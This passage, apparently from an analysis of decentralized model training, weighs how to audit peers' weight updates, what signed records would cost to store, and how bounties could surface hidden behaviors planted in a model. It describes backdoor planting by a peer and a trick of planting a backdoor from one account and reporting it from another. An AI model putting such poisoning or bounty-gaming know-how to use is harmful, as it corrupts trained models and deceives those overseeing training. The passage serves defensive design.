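Proof would require signed records of each peer's inputs, weights and averages, and reproducible software. An auditor could then repeat the seven hours of work for all 12 outsiders, about 84 machine-hours, and find the peer whose weights did not follow from its inputs. For the smaller example network of 35 peers, the earlier estimate of about 310 GB of records per peer per day implies roughly 430 TB over a 40-day run. Keeping one checkpoint a day instead of 20 would cut this to about 90 TB, but the auditor might then have to repeat up to a day's work to check one interval.

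If the peers stored these records themselves, an honest peer whose disk failed ten months later could not defend itself. If the operator stored them, everyone would have to trust the operator not to lose or alter them, though signed hashes would at least expose an alteration. All peers would also have to run the slower reproducible software throughout.

Signed records of the text are much smaller and would show which first-stage peer supplied any passage that doesn't match the published dataset. If a passage does match, no peer did anything wrong.

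A bounty might encourage people to search for hidden behaviors while stakes are locked. But it would have to be smaller than the culprit's loss, or someone could profit by planting a backdoor from one account and reporting it from another. Truebit had to require large deposits because of the same trick. With a stake of 101 and no withheld pay, the largest safe bounty is about ten days' pay, though a search might take months and find nothing.
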